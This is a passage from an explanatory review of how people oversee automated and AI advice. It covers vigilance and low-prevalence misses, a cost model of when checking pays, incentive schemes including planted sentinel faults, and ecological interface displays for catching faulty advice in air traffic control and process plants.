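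Detections declined in both groups, and both rated the work as demanding and stressful. Grier and colleagues concluded that the students were trying hard and running out of mental resources. But the ratings show only that the task felt hard, and it may also feel hard to someone whose mind keeps wandering and who has to keep refocusing. The decline was smaller among students who pressed for good parts, but the scoring may have overstated their performance, because the researchers counted a detection whenever a student pressed nothing for a damaged part, even if her attention had lapsed.

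More recent evidence favours mind wandering as the explanation. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) analysed 60 people who searched for a T among Ls over 1,420 trials. The target appeared on 10% of trials for some participants and 50% for others. After a quarter of the trials, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses target rarity explained little more once the researchers took mind wandering into account. They concluded that mind wandering explains much of the low-prevalence effect, though probably not all of it.

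That conclusion calls for caution because Dewis and colleagues could not assign people to let their minds wander, so something else, such as tiredness, might have caused both the wandering and the misses. People searching for rare targets also reported more wandering on trials with a target, but not clearly more on trials without one, which made up 90% of their trials. If inattention caused most of the misses, sensitivity should fall when targets are rare, but the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues found no reliable fall.

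How far either account applies to AI advice depends on how long the evidence stays available. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that vigilance experiments use brief signals, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. A clinician whose mind drifts while reading a drafted message can reread it, but an operator who misses a signal on a live display may not be able to see it again.

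### Attention that follows experience

An alert overseer can also miss a fault while attending to something else. In *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) describe complacency as a shift of attention from the automated task to manual tasks. In the eye-tracking studies they review, people who missed automation failures had looked less at the part of the screen showing the automated process. Moving that part to the centre of the screen did not solve the problem, so people have to attend to the process as well as look at it.

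Gouraud and colleagues give the example of an Eastern Airlines crew who were preoccupied with a red light in the cockpit and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged. The aircraft slowly descended until it crashed in clear weather.

An overseer learns from each uneventful check that the next one will probably be uneventful too. If she has other work waiting, she may reasonably spend the time on that instead, depending on how much effort checking takes and how much harm a missed fault would do. This helps explain why, in the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, steady reliability made people worse monitors only when they had other tasks.

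People are slow to learn how rare faults are, and they may be equally slow to revise that expectation. *Detecting rare targets*, from the British security research centre CREST, reports that people's long-term experience of how often targets appear influences them more than recent trials or predictions about what comes next. If the same is true of AI advice, a memo warning staff about a new kind of error may influence them less than months of good advice.

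People also need to be able to tell which system they are learning about. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, gave students an automated aid for classifying shapes. Reliability affected performance more when the reliable and unreliable aids appeared in separate sessions than when a second experiment mixed aids of different reliability at random. A clinician who uses several AI tools in one record system may also struggle to tell which one they are learning about. The evidence is indirect, since the students were making split-second judgements and even the better aid in the first experiment was wrong 18% of the time.

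### Losing track of the situation

Some machines only gather or analyse information, while others recommend decisions or carry them out. The "degree of automation" is how much of this work the machine does. A meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues found that a higher degree of automation reduces workload and improves routine performance, but people become less aware of the situation and do worse when the automation fails and they have to take over. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) calls this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the trees, the harder they fall.

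Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. It takes time to build, so looking in the right place may not be enough to catch a fault. An air traffic controller who has left software to keep aircraft apart may look at two of them and still have to work out where they are heading.

Griffiths and colleagues tested the effect with 204 students in simulated air traffic control. For half the students, the software highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student judged whether the aircraft would come too close to each other. For the other half, the software itself detected such conflicts and moved one of the aircraft. Both versions failed on the same six of 30 conflicts.

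Students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it missed. The two groups did not differ reliably in how many they resolved, and the reduction in workload was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore supports only part of the lumberjack account. The cause of the delay is also unclear, because Griffiths and colleagues did not measure situation awareness. Students with the less automated version intervened more often when aircraft were in no danger, so they may have been quicker partly because they needed less evidence to act.

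When a student rated her trust one point above her usual level on a ten-point scale, her odds of resolving a missed conflict were 1.36 times higher. In an earlier experiment by the same group, however, rising trust made people slower. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that higher trust may sometimes mean that a person has learned when the automation will work. Each extra point of reported workload reduced the odds of resolving a missed conflict by a factor of 1.75.

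One conflict in five went wrong in the experiment, so it did not test rare faults and bears on them only indirectly. Organisations have more reason to hand a task over to a machine that seldom fails, and the person then gets little practice at taking it back. An advisory system leaves the final decision to the person, but if she sees its recommendation before thinking about the case, she may never develop the understanding she needs to question it.

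### Different causes, different remedies

If overseers miss faults because their criterion is too strict, the organisation can change the consequences they face for errors. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards helped people find rare targets, although rarity still influenced them more than reward did. In the example with d′ = 2, an employer who wants 84% of faults caught has to tolerate 19 mistaken objections for every correct one. Reprimanding overseers for the mistaken objections would make their criterion stricter again.

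Slowing people down should help if they give up too soon. Wolfe and colleagues tried this in 2007, along with six other changes to the task. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also produced more false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. A looser criterion would produce this combination of more detections and more false alarms. The evidence on delay is mixed, since Caruso and colleagues cite another experiment in which forced delays reduced the shift.

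When people never look at the evidence, bringing it closer to the decision may help. Telling them where they have looked seems to do little, since eye-movement feedback failed to improve visual search.

The two explanations of the vigilance decrement lead to opposite designs. If concentration runs out, the task should demand less of the overseer, as Grier and colleagues recommend. If her mind wanders because the task is dull, an easier task could make the problem worse, and she may need more to do. Shorter spells of checking are safer while the dispute continues, since they should help in either case.

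Rest should do little to help someone who ignores the system because it has always been right. She needs fewer competing tasks, or a reason to expect that the next check will find something. If she has lost track of the situation, the remedy is to give her back part of the task, which takes some of the time and effort that the automation saved. Avoiding a 12-second delay could justify that extra work for a controller with two aircraft converging, but hardly for a clinician who has all afternoon to answer a message.

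## When is it worth checking advice that is nearly always right?

Skipping a check is sometimes the right decision. Checking takes time, and when faults are rare and fairly easy to fix later, that time can outweigh the harm that checking would prevent. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives a simple model of when skipping is the better choice.

### Checking as a search

The model treats a fault as something hidden that the overseer is looking for. It builds on search theory, which Koopman set out in a 1946 report for the US Navy. If someone looks steadily, with no idea where the object is, the chance that she still hasn't found it shrinks by the same proportion every minute. When advice contains a fault, the chance of finding it within V minutes is:

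s(V) = 1 − exp(−V/κ)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in Lijo's example |
|---|---|---|
| V | Minutes of checking | The overseer chooses it |
| κ (kappa) | Average minutes it takes to find a fault that is there | 5 |
| q | Fault rate | Varies |
| R | Minutes it takes to repair a fault the overseer finds | 10 |
| c | Minutes it costs someone to deal with a fault she misses | 600 |

R is a repair cost here, not the cost of a false rejection as in the criterion formula. With κ = 5, five minutes of checking finds 63% of faults and ten minutes finds 86%. The expected cost of a piece of advice, in minutes, is:

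V + q × [s(V) × R + (1 − s(V)) × c]

Finding a fault saves c − R = 590 minutes. In the first minute of checking, the overseer has roughly a one-in-five chance of finding a fault if there is one, so that minute saves about q × 590/5 = 118q minutes on average. It is worth spending only if 118q is more than 1, which means a fault rate above 0.85%. In general, checking pays only above this break-even fault rate:

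q† = κ/(c − R)

Above it, each further minute is worth less than the one before, because the overseer has probably already found any fault that was there. She should stop when the next minute would save exactly one minute, that is, when q × (c − R)/κ × exp(−V/κ) = 1. Solving for V gives the best checking time:

V* = κ ln(q/q†)

| Fault rate | Best checking time | Share of faults caught | Faults let through per 10,000 cases |
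|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 85 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 85 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 85 |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 50 |
| 0.1% | None | 0% | 10 |

At a 1% fault rate, an ideal overseer spends 50 seconds on each case and misses 85% of the faults. Her checking lowers the expected loss per case only from 6 minutes to 5.93, counting the time she spends on it. An auditor therefore can't conclude from a high miss rate alone that an overseer is complacent, and also needs to know how long checking takes and how much harm a missed fault does.

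### Why better advice saves time first

The last column of the table stays at 85 until checking stops, because the overseer checks until the chance that a fault is present and still hidden has fallen to q†, whatever the fault rate was at the start. She reaches that point sooner when the advice is better. When the fault rate falls from 10% to 1%, she saves 11.5 minutes per case but lets through just as many faults. A more reliable system reduces the number of faults that get through only when the fault rate is below 0.85%, where she no longer checks at all.

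This result is awkward for a hospital that buys a more accurate system to protect patients. In the range where checking is worthwhile, the hospital would do better to make checking quicker. Halving κ to 2.5 minutes would halve the break-even rate and reduce the faults that get through from 85 to 42 per 10,000. At a 10% fault rate, the overseer would also finish sooner, in 7.9 minutes. At a 1% fault rate, she would take 2.1 minutes instead of 0.8, because checking would now be worthwhile.

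Overseers also need to know the fault rate before they can safely stop checking. Lijo calculates that 352 audited cases in a row without a fault would show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 0.85%. As a rule of thumb, ruling out a fault rate of q† takes about 3/q† cases. The auditors would have to find essentially every fault, so an overseer's routine 50-second checks would not count. A system with a true fault rate of 0.5% would be good enough, but it would get through 352 cases without a fault only about 17% of the time.

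### What over-trust costs

Suppose the true fault rate is 10% but the overseer believes it is 1%. She checks for 50 seconds instead of 12.3 minutes, and ten times as many faults get through. Counting the repairs she no longer makes, she appears to save about 12 minutes per case. The extra missed faults cost someone about 46 minutes, so the net loss is about 33.5 minutes. When the overseer underestimates the fault rate by a factor of m and still does some checking, the loss is:

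κ × (m − 1 − ln m)

Lijo advises erring on the side of distrust, because overestimating the fault rate tenfold wastes only 7 minutes in the same example. This advice is good at a 10% fault rate but bad when faults are rare. At 1%, an overseer who underestimates the rate tenfold stops checking and loses about four seconds per case, since the right amount of checking was under a minute. One who overestimates it tenfold still wastes 7 minutes. In this example, overestimating the rate loses more time than underestimating it when the true rate is below about 3%.

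The harm from a missed fault matters as much as the fault rate. If a missed fault wastes 6,000 minutes instead of 600, the break-even fault rate falls to about 0.08%, and a 1% fault rate again justifies 12 minutes of checking.

A separate model suggests that over-trust can also make results worse as the AI gets better. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker who divides limited time among projects. If she judges the AI correctly, her total output rises as the AI improves. If she overrates it, she may spread her time so thinly that, over some range, total output falls as the AI improves. If she underrates it, output still rises, but more slowly.

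### When the assumptions fail

Lijo assumes that each case has at most one fault that matters, that repairs always work, and that the overseer decides in advance how long to check and never mistakes sound advice for faulty advice. If she instead stops as soon as she finds a fault, the number of faults that get through is no longer quite constant and rises slightly as the advice improves, from 60 per 10,000 at a 30% fault rate to 84 at 2%.

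The shape of the search matters more. Lijo tried detection curves in which faults get easier or harder to find as the check goes on. With these curves, the logarithmic formula failed and the number of missed faults varied with the fault rate. Over-trust still made the work neither slower nor more accurate in any of 12 comparisons. Some searches can also be completed. In Lijo's experiment with an AI reviewer, the reviewer could look up every figure in a document, and it then missed nothing. Nobody has yet tested the model's predictions on people.

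Many checks also require setup time that the model does not include, such as the time to open a chart three screens away. If setup takes two minutes, the break-even rate in the example rises from 0.85% to about 1.8%. An overseer facing a 1.7% fault rate would then rightly check nothing, and 170 faults per 10,000 would get through, twice as many as without the setup time.

The most doubtful assumption is that κ stays the same as faults become rarer. *The Institutional Window* (2026) assumes that people gain skill by dealing with AI failures and lose it when they hand cases over to the AI. The rarer the failures, the larger the share of cases people must work through themselves to keep their skill. For radiologists, the model puts that share above 90%. Checking correct output can also build skill, but this removes the problem only if it teaches as much as diagnosing a failure. Suppose the fault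 rate falls from 10% to 2% while loss of practice doubles κ to 10 minutes. The number of faults getting through then roughly doubles, from 85 to 169 per 10,000, even though the advice is wrong only a fifth as often.

### Whose time and whose harm?

So far the overseer has counted the full loss from a missed fault as if it were her own. Often it falls on a patient or a customer. Suppose a missed fault causes a total loss of 600 minutes, but the clinician who missed it expects to lose only 60, dealing with a complaint and redoing the work. Her own break-even rate is 5/(60 − 10) = 10%, so at or below that fault rate she does best for herself by not checking at all. At exactly 10%, not checking makes the total loss about 42 minutes per case greater than it would be with the best amount of checking.

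This looks like over-trust, but it needs a different remedy. Telling the clinician the true fault rate would not help, because she already knows it.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) analyses this gap in a model where workers can do a task by hand, give it to the AI and check the result, or give it to the AI and not check. Each worker chooses the option that suits her, and the institution then values the outcome by its own standards. A small difference in checking ability can change which option a worker chooses. In the paper's example, making the AI more accurate lowers the value of some workers' output, because workers who are efficient at the task but poor at checking stop doing it by hand. None of these workers is biased or misinformed, though overestimating the AI makes the losses worse.

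It is hard to tell from experiments whether people trust an AI too much or see little reason to check its advice. Lijo reanalyses one in which management consultants worked on a task that the researchers had chosen because the AI model handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with AI and some guidance on using it took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. Using the AI saved time overall only if catching and undoing a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes. The consultants may have trusted the AI too much, or they may have checked less carefully because no real client would suffer.

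An institution's interests also differ from the public's. A hospital that pays no compensation for an injury has little financial reason to prevent it. One response is to make the organisation that uses an AI system liable, but *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) finds that this can be desirable only if it leads the organisation to monitor the system.

### Why it gets expensive to pay for checking

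An employer who does want faults caught can try to give the reviewer an incentive to check. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argued in 2025 that this becomes harder as AI improves, and called the problem the human-AI contracting paradox. An employer can see results but usually can't see effort. A reviewer who signs everything unread is right whenever the AI is right, so a reviewer paid for right results earns nearly as much without checking.

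With κ = 5, an eight-minute check finds about 80% of faults. Suppose the reviewer either does that check or signs off without reading, and earns a bonus for every right result. If the fault rate is q, checking raises her chance of the bonus by 0.8q, so the bonus must be worth at least 8/(0.8q) = 10/q minutes of her pay to make checking worthwhile for her. That is 100 minutes' pay per case at a 10% fault rate, 1,000 at 1% and 10,000 at 0.1%. The employer would pay this bonus in most cases, because nearly every result is right.

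If a missed fault causes 6,000 minutes of harm, an eight-minute check at a 1% fault rate prevents about 48 minutes of harm on average. The check is well worth doing, but it would not make sense for an employer to pay 1,000 minutes' wages for it. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, firms in this position may reasonably delay adopting the AI, let it run without human review and accept some failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

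Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, extend the argument by proving that expected pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/q when pay rises linearly with the number of right results. Rewarding only a random sample of cases doesn't help, since each reward must then be larger. They prove a weaker bound, which grows with the logarithm of 1/q, for more complicated rules based on accuracy. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, find the same free-riding effect in a model of investment, where better AI makes success more likely even if the worker shirks.

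The paradox is less general than it sounds, for two reasons. First, these proofs assume that reviewers cannot be fined. At a 1% fault rate, an employer could pay 10 minutes' wages per case and deduct 1,000 minutes' wages for each missed fault. The reviewer would have just enough reason to check, and her expected pay would cover her eight minutes' work. But she would occasionally lose about 17 hours' pay for one mistake, which many people would refuse to risk and some could not afford. She would also have a strong motive to reject anything doubtful.

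The other reason is that the proof of the logarithmic bound requires a single payment rule to work at every fault rate. An employer who knows the rate is 1% could pay a bonus for each batch of 100 cases with no missed fault. A reviewer who checks every case has an 82% chance of earning it, and one who checks none has a 37% chance. A bonus of about 1,770 minutes' pay per batch is then enough, which averages between 14 and 15 minutes' pay per case instead of 1,000. But the employer has to find every fault the reviewer missed, either by checking the whole batch again or by waiting for the harm to appear.

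### Planted faults

As a remedy, Yin and colleagues propose that the employer make the AI give a wrong answer in a small share of cases, called sentinel tasks, and pay the reviewer a bonus for correcting one. The reviewer's reward for checking then depends on how often the employer plants faults rather than how often the AI fails by itself.

If the employer plants a fault in 5% of cases, the reviewer in the example needs a bonus of 8/(0.05 × 0.8) = 200 minutes' pay for each planted fault she corrects. The bonuses average eight minutes' pay per case, just enough to compensate her for checking, and this average stays the same whether the real fault rate is 1% or 0.01%. The employer already knows the right answers to the planted cases, so it doesn't have to audit the others.

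The scheme fails if reviewers can spot planted faults without checking, because they will then check only those. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's past mistakes or altering its output to resemble its natural errors. If reviewers can only guess which cases are planted, they still have some reason to check the rest.

The evidence that this works comes from simulated workers who follow the model's own formula for effort. It shows that the scheme is coherent, but not how a tired radiologist would respond to it. The model also assumes that reviewers never turn a right answer into a wrong one, so they have no incentive to avoid false rejections. An employer would have to reward reviewers for accepting correct advice too, using cases with known answers. In live use, someone would also have to catch any planted fault that the reviewer missed before it reached a patient.

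Medical laboratories must process samples whose known results are withheld from them alongside real patients' samples, or face sanctions. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes this practice and proposes measuring how well people at AI companies catch problems that automated monitors pass to them. It found that no company had run or published such a test.

### Other remedies

An employer who can observe checking can pay for it directly. In the model by Huang and colleagues, such payments lead more workers to check and reduce the harm from unchecked delegation, though the effect depends on workers' ability. Giving workers a larger share of the benefit from success improves some workers' output but can cost the institution more than it gains from others. In practice, an employer can often observe only a proxy for checking, such as how long a document stays open, and workers could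 then earn the payment by leaving documents open without checking them.

Some research supports deliberately using a less reliable AI. Athey, Bryan and Gans, in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, showed in theory that an employer who needs human effort may invest less in the AI's reliability. Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, had 181 professional recruiters review 44 résumés, and those with the better AI put in less effort and were less accurate. But in Lijo's model, a reviewer who knows the fault rate takes longer with a less reliable system and lets at least as many faults through. Planted faults can keep people attentive without adding real ones, so they seem the better choice wherever an employer can plant them safely.

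Making faults more predictable looks more promising. Suppose the overall fault rate is 1%, but an overseer can separate the nine cases in ten that have a rate of 0.1% from the rest, which have a rate of 9.1%. With Lijo's original figures, she should skip the first group and spend about 12 minutes on each case in the second. Her average checking time rises from 0.8 to 1.2 minutes per case, while the faults getting through fall from 85 to about 18 per 10,000 cases. The lung pathology trial suggests that such sorting is sometimes possible, since the model's wrong predictions all came from the cases where it was least confident. In the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon says that knowing when to let the AI take a task is a skill in its own right. The unchecked group still needs its own run of clean audits, and a new version of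 the system would need another.

Cachon also recommends making inspection faster or easier, which helps whoever bears the burden of checking. If the eight-minute check took four minutes and found as many faults, every bonus in the examples would halve. If κ fell from 5 minutes to 2.5, the clinician who expects to lose only 60 minutes over a missed fault would start checking at a fault rate of 5% instead of 10%, with no change in her pay or beliefs.

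## What must a display show to make a fault visible?

Changing what the overseer sees can make checking quicker. A conventional control-room display gives each sensor its own indicator and leaves the operator to remember how the readings should relate. Suppose a tank takes in 5 litres of water a minute and lets out 3, while its level gauge stays still. Each reading looks normal, but the tank should be gaining 2 litres a minute, so either a sensor is wrong or the tank is leaking. An ecological interface shows such relations directly, for example by drawing the flows and the level together so that a mismatch distorts the picture.

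Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen introduced ecological interface design in 1992 to improve safety in industrial plants. *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control* (van Paassen, Borst and colleagues, 2018) traces the word "ecological" to the psychologist James Gibson, who studied how people and animals guide their movements by what they see. A driver can see where the road is clear, so she doesn't calculate her distance from every obstacle. Operators of a nuclear plant can't see heat and water moving through the pipes, so Vicente and Rasmussen proposed a display that shows the limits of safe operation as plainly as a driver sees the edges of a road.

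They were especially concerned with events that nobody had anticipated. Bijsterbosch (2015) explains their reasoning in *Ecological Interface Design*, a thesis on sensor failures in air traffic control. Operators handle familiar events by habit, and they may have a procedure for problems the designers foresaw. When nobody foresaw a problem, operators have to reason from how the system works, so the display should show them how it works.

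### How and why

Designers use Rasmussen's abstraction hierarchy to decide what to draw. It describes a system at five levels, from its purpose down to its physical parts. He modelled it on how experts shift their attention between purposes and equipment as they solve a problem. The table applies it to keeping aircraft apart and to a cooling system from a type of nuclear power plant, which Ham and Yoon (2001) used in *Design of information content and layout for process control*.

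| Level | What it describes | Nuclear cooling system | Keeping aircraft apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the system is for | Generating the electricity demanded, safely | Safe and efficient flights |
| Abstract function | The laws and principles that govern it | Conservation of mass and energy | Motion of aircraft relative to one another |
| Generalised function | What has to happen, whatever the equipment | Heating, cooling, flow of water | Manoeuvring, obstruction by other traffic |
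| Physical function | What the equipment does | Steam generation, condensation, turbine operation | Aircraft, radar, position broadcasts |
| Physical form | Where the parts are and what condition they are in | Location and condition of pumps and valves | Locations of aircraft |

Means-ends links connect the levels. An operator can follow a link up to see why something is there, or down to see how it is achieved. For example, the links up from a valve show that it controls the flow of water into a steam generator, that this flow keeps the mass of water there in balance, and that this balance keeps the plant safe. Following the same links down from safety shows how the valve helps achieve it.

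One part can serve several purposes, so the links form a web. In the cooling system, the flow of water into a steam generator affects both the water level and the pressure. An operator who sees only the level may correct it and upset the pressure.

A bad sensor reading enters near the bottom of the hierarchy. The computer uses it to calculate flows or motions, then balances or distances, and finally a recommendation meant to serve the system's purpose. The computer may do every calculation correctly, so the overseer has to follow the links from the advice back down to the reading to find the fault.

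### Drawing the safe speeds and headings

The solution space diagram is an ecological interface for keeping aircraft apart. Researchers at Delft University of Technology designed it for pilots and later adapted it for air traffic controllers, who must keep aircraft at the same altitude at least 5 nautical miles apart. A conventional aid predicts how close two aircraft will come and issues a warning or an instruction. The diagram instead shows every speed and heading open to one aircraft and marks those that would bring it too close to another.

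Suppose aircraft A is flying north at 400 knots (nautical miles per hour). Aircraft B, at the same altitude, is 20 nautical miles north and 20 nautical miles east of A, flying west at 400 knots. Both will reach the same point in three minutes. The diagram for A takes four steps to build.

1. Draw A's options as points around a centre. The direction from the centre is A's heading and the distance from the centre is its speed. If A can fly at 350 to 450 knots, its options form a ring between two circles.
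2. On a map, draw a circle with a radius of 5 miles around B, and two lines from A that just touch its sides. If A's motion relative to B points between these lines, A will eventually enter the circle. At a distance of d miles, the angle between the lines is 2 × arcsin(5/d). B is 28.3 miles away, so the angle is 20.4°.
3. Transfer this triangle to the diagram and shift it by B's own velocity, so that its tip lies at the point for "west at 400 knots". The controller can now check A's actual speed and heading against the triangle without working out any relative motion.
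4. Remove the triangle from the ring. The remaining area contains A's safe speeds and headings.

At 400 knots, every heading within about 20° of north falls inside the triangle. A can turn 21° to the right and pass behind B, or 21° to the left and pass in front. Slowing down alone would not work, because A would have to drop to about 278 knots, well below its minimum speed.

The designers needed several attempts to find the shift in the third step. Most pilots don't think in relative speeds, so the unshifted triangle meant little to them. Van Paassen and colleagues later learned that roboticists had worked out similar diagrams, and that a naval instrument for steering among other ships, first made in 1892, used the same principles.

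The diagram leaves the choice of a safe speed and heading to the controller. It also lets her judge a recommendation by where it falls on the diagram. If software advised A to fly at 400 knots on a heading of 10°, she would see the point inside the triangle and know the advice was faulty.

### One bad position report

That check assumes the triangle is in the right place. In the Delft design, ground radar determines where each aircraft appears on the controller's screen, but the triangles use data from ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their own positions and speeds. Bijsterbosch reviewed studies from Europe and China, published between 2008 and 2013, and found reported errors of up to 7.5 nautical miles. Congestion on the radio frequency was one of the main causes. For an aircraft flying at 400 knots, a position 7.5 miles behind it is just over a minute old.

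If B's broadcast position lags by that much, the radar still places B correctly, but the diagram treats it as 27.5 miles east of A instead of 20.

| | B's true position | B's broadcast position |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from A | 28.3 miles | 34.0 miles |
| Direction from A | 45° | 54° |
| Width of the triangle | 20.4° | 16.9° |
| Headings inside the triangle at 400 knots | 340° to 20° | 1° to 35° |

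The display now shows a false safe area from 340° to 1°, where any heading would bring A within 5 miles of B. It also shows headings from 20° to 35° as dangerous, although they are safe.

Suppose A is on a heading of 10° when an advisory system calculates the smallest turn that avoids B. It recommends turning 10° left, to due north, because the broadcast position implies that A will then pass 5.3 miles from B. In fact, due north is the collision course. On its original heading, A would have passed about 2.5 miles from B, which is too close but not a collision.

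The diagram supports this bad advice because both use the same broadcast. To catch the fault, the controller has to compare the diagram with the radar picture. The triangle opens towards 54°, but B appears at 45° on the radar. The mismatch also helps with diagnosis, because the triangle points to a place behind B on its path, which suggests that B's broadcast position is lagging.

### Why distance hides the error

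The same error is harder to see when B is farther away. If B is d miles from A and flying at right angles to the line between them, an error of 7.5 miles along B's path turns the triangle by arctan(7.5/d).

| Distance to B | Triangle turns by | Half the triangle's width |
|---|---|---|
| 10 miles | 36.9° | 23.6° |
| 20 miles | 20.6° | 13.5° |
| 40 miles | 10.6° | 7.1° |
| 50 miles | 8.5° | 5.7° |
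| 100 miles | 4.3° | 2.9° |

The visible discrepancy shrinks with distance, but the diagram is no less wrong. At every distance in the table, the triangle has turned by more than half its width, so a collision course falls in the area that looks safe. A longer distance gives the controller more time, and the mismatch becomes easier to see as the aircraft get closer. Bijsterbosch found position errors at long distances practically impossible to notice with the naked eye, and kept his test conflicts within 50 miles.

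The angle of view matters too. In the example with A and B, the triangle turned by only 9° because B's path was oblique to A's line of sight. If B is flying straight towards A or straight away, the triangle doesn't turn at all. Its width still changes, but to notice the fault the controller would have to know how wide it should be.

Other traffic can also hide the mismatch. When several aircraft are in line, the narrow triangle of the farthest one disappears inside the wide triangle of the nearest. The controller then needs a way to tell which triangle belongs to which aircraft. A 2017 experiment tested whether highlighting the matching pairs helps people diagnose faulty advice.

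### Two independent sources in one picture

The controller can see that B's report is lagging only because radar and ADS-B locate B separately and her screen shows both results together. If a designer tidied up the screen by drawing the aircraft at their broadcast positions as well, B's symbol and its triangle would match, but both would be wrong by 7.5 miles. The false safe area would still be there, and the controller could not tell from the screen that it was false.

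A fault in the data becomes visible when the overseer can compare two independent sources in one picture. Two receivers that pick up the same broadcast are not independent, because both will repeat any error in it. Independent sources on separate screens are better, but the overseer has to remember one while looking at the other and may not think to compare them. Displays commonly merge all the available data into a single best estimate, which gives the overseer a cleaner picture but nothing to check it against.

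In an industrial plant, a physical law can take the place of a second sensor. The tank readings at the start are suspicious because water doesn't vanish. But if the plant has no outflow meter and the computer calculates the outflow from the other two readings, it will report 5 litres a minute. The water will appear to balance, and the operator will have no reason to suspect a leak or a bad sensor.

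Diagnosing a fault takes more evidence than detecting one. With three readings and one law, the operator knows that something is wrong, but the fault could be in any of the sensors or in the tank itself. Each additional independent relation between readings narrows the possibilities. For example, if a second meter further down the outlet pipe also reads 3 litres a minute, the outflow reading is probably right, and she can concentrate on the inflow meter, the level gauge and the tank.

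Comparing sources does not help when the fault is an assumption built into the display. Early versions of the Delft diagram for pilots assumed that an aircraft could turn instantly. A pilot who chose a heading just outside the triangle could still end up in conflict, because the aircraft kept moving during the turn. This could happen even if every position report was accurate and every triangle matched its aircraft. The designers later enlarged the triangles to allow for the time spent turning, assuming that pilots turn in the customary way.

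### Tests in simulated plants

Most experiments on ecological interfaces come from process control, where people run a simulated plant and look for faults in it. Ham and Yoon list several by Vicente and his colleagues that used a simulation with two water reservoirs. In one, by Pawlak and Vicente (1996), people detected faults faster and diagnosed them more accurately with an ecological interface than with a display that showed only physical readings. In another, people needed a theoretical understanding of the process to benefit fully from the ecological interface.

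Those interfaces both gave people more information than the conventional displays and drew it in geometric shapes. To test whether the information itself helped, Ham and Yoon used plain numbers and simple bars on every display and varied only the levels of the hierarchy shown and the grouping of items.

*The Effects of Providing Functionally Abstracted Information in Process Control Tasks* (Ham and Yoon, 2000) summarises three such experiments. In the first, people diagnosed faults best when the display added generalised functions, such as flow rates, to the physical readings. Adding mass and energy balances instead helped less. This may be because the balances sit two levels above the physical readings, and the display left out the level that connects them through means-ends links. These particular faults may also have been easier to find from flow rates.

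In the next experiment, 12 students saw the physical readings and flow rates, and some also saw the balances. Average diagnosis time was 220 seconds without the balances, 140 seconds with them, and 126 seconds when the display also grouped related items. Individual times varied so much that these differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.31).

In the last experiment, which was harder, fifteen graduate students had to bring the plant to specified targets, hold it there, and diagnose a fault that occurred partway through while they kept the plant running. The revised grouping made the means-ends links more explicit by placing each balance with the flows, levels and pressures that determined it. Some students didn't finish the diagnosis within the time limit, so the researchers compared ranks instead of times.

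| Average result | Readings and flow rates | Balances added | Balances added and items grouped by means-ends links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank for diagnosis time (1 is fastest, 15 slowest) | 10.6 | 8.8 | 4.6 |
| Deviation from targets before the fault | 324 | 310 | 271 |
| Deviation from targets after the fault | 394 | 210 | 59 |
| Alarms for exceeding a limit | 89 | 44 | 25 |

The comparison between the last two columns is the most informative, because both displays contained the same information. Grouping it by means-ends links led to significantly faster diagnosis and reduced the deviation after the fault by 72%. Before the fault, the three displays did not differ significantly, so an organisation that tested them only during normal operation would have seen little reason to prefer one.

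The experiment had only five students per display. The grouping also put parts of the same subsystem side by side, which may explain some of the benefit. Every run contained a fault, so the students had good reason to look for one. They were diagnosing equipment faults, such as a valve stuck shut, rather than judging automated advice. The results are good evidence that visible means-ends links help people who are already searching for a cause, but they do not show that the links would alert someone who expects the advice to be right.

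Burns (2000) measured fault detection separately from diagnosis, using a simulated coal-fired power plant that Bijsterbosch describes as having 402 variables. She compared three ecological displays that differed in how close together they presented linked items, both on the screen and in time. People detected faults fastest with the display that placed linked items close together in space but not in time. They diagnosed faults fastest and most accurately with the display that placed them close together in both.

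This may be because an odd reading stands out more when the display shows less, but tracing its cause requires seeing the related readings together. Whatever the reason, choosing a display by detection speed alone would have meant rejecting the one that was best for diagnosis.

There is also some evidence from professionals. In a study by Jamieson (2003), also summarised by Bijsterbosch, petrochemical operators with ecological interfaces finished trials faster, diagnosed faults more accurately and responded more effectively than those with existing displays. In another test, an ecological display for pilots made malfunctioning flaps and engines more obvious and improved pilots' awareness of terrain, but it also increased their workload.

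### When a convincing picture has bad data behind it

Vicente himself objected that ecological interfaces make the state of a system so easy to see that operators may forget they are looking at a drawing made from sensor readings. If a reading is wrong, the picture may be just as clear and persuasive as a correct one. For example, the false safe area in the solution space diagram looks exactly like a real one.

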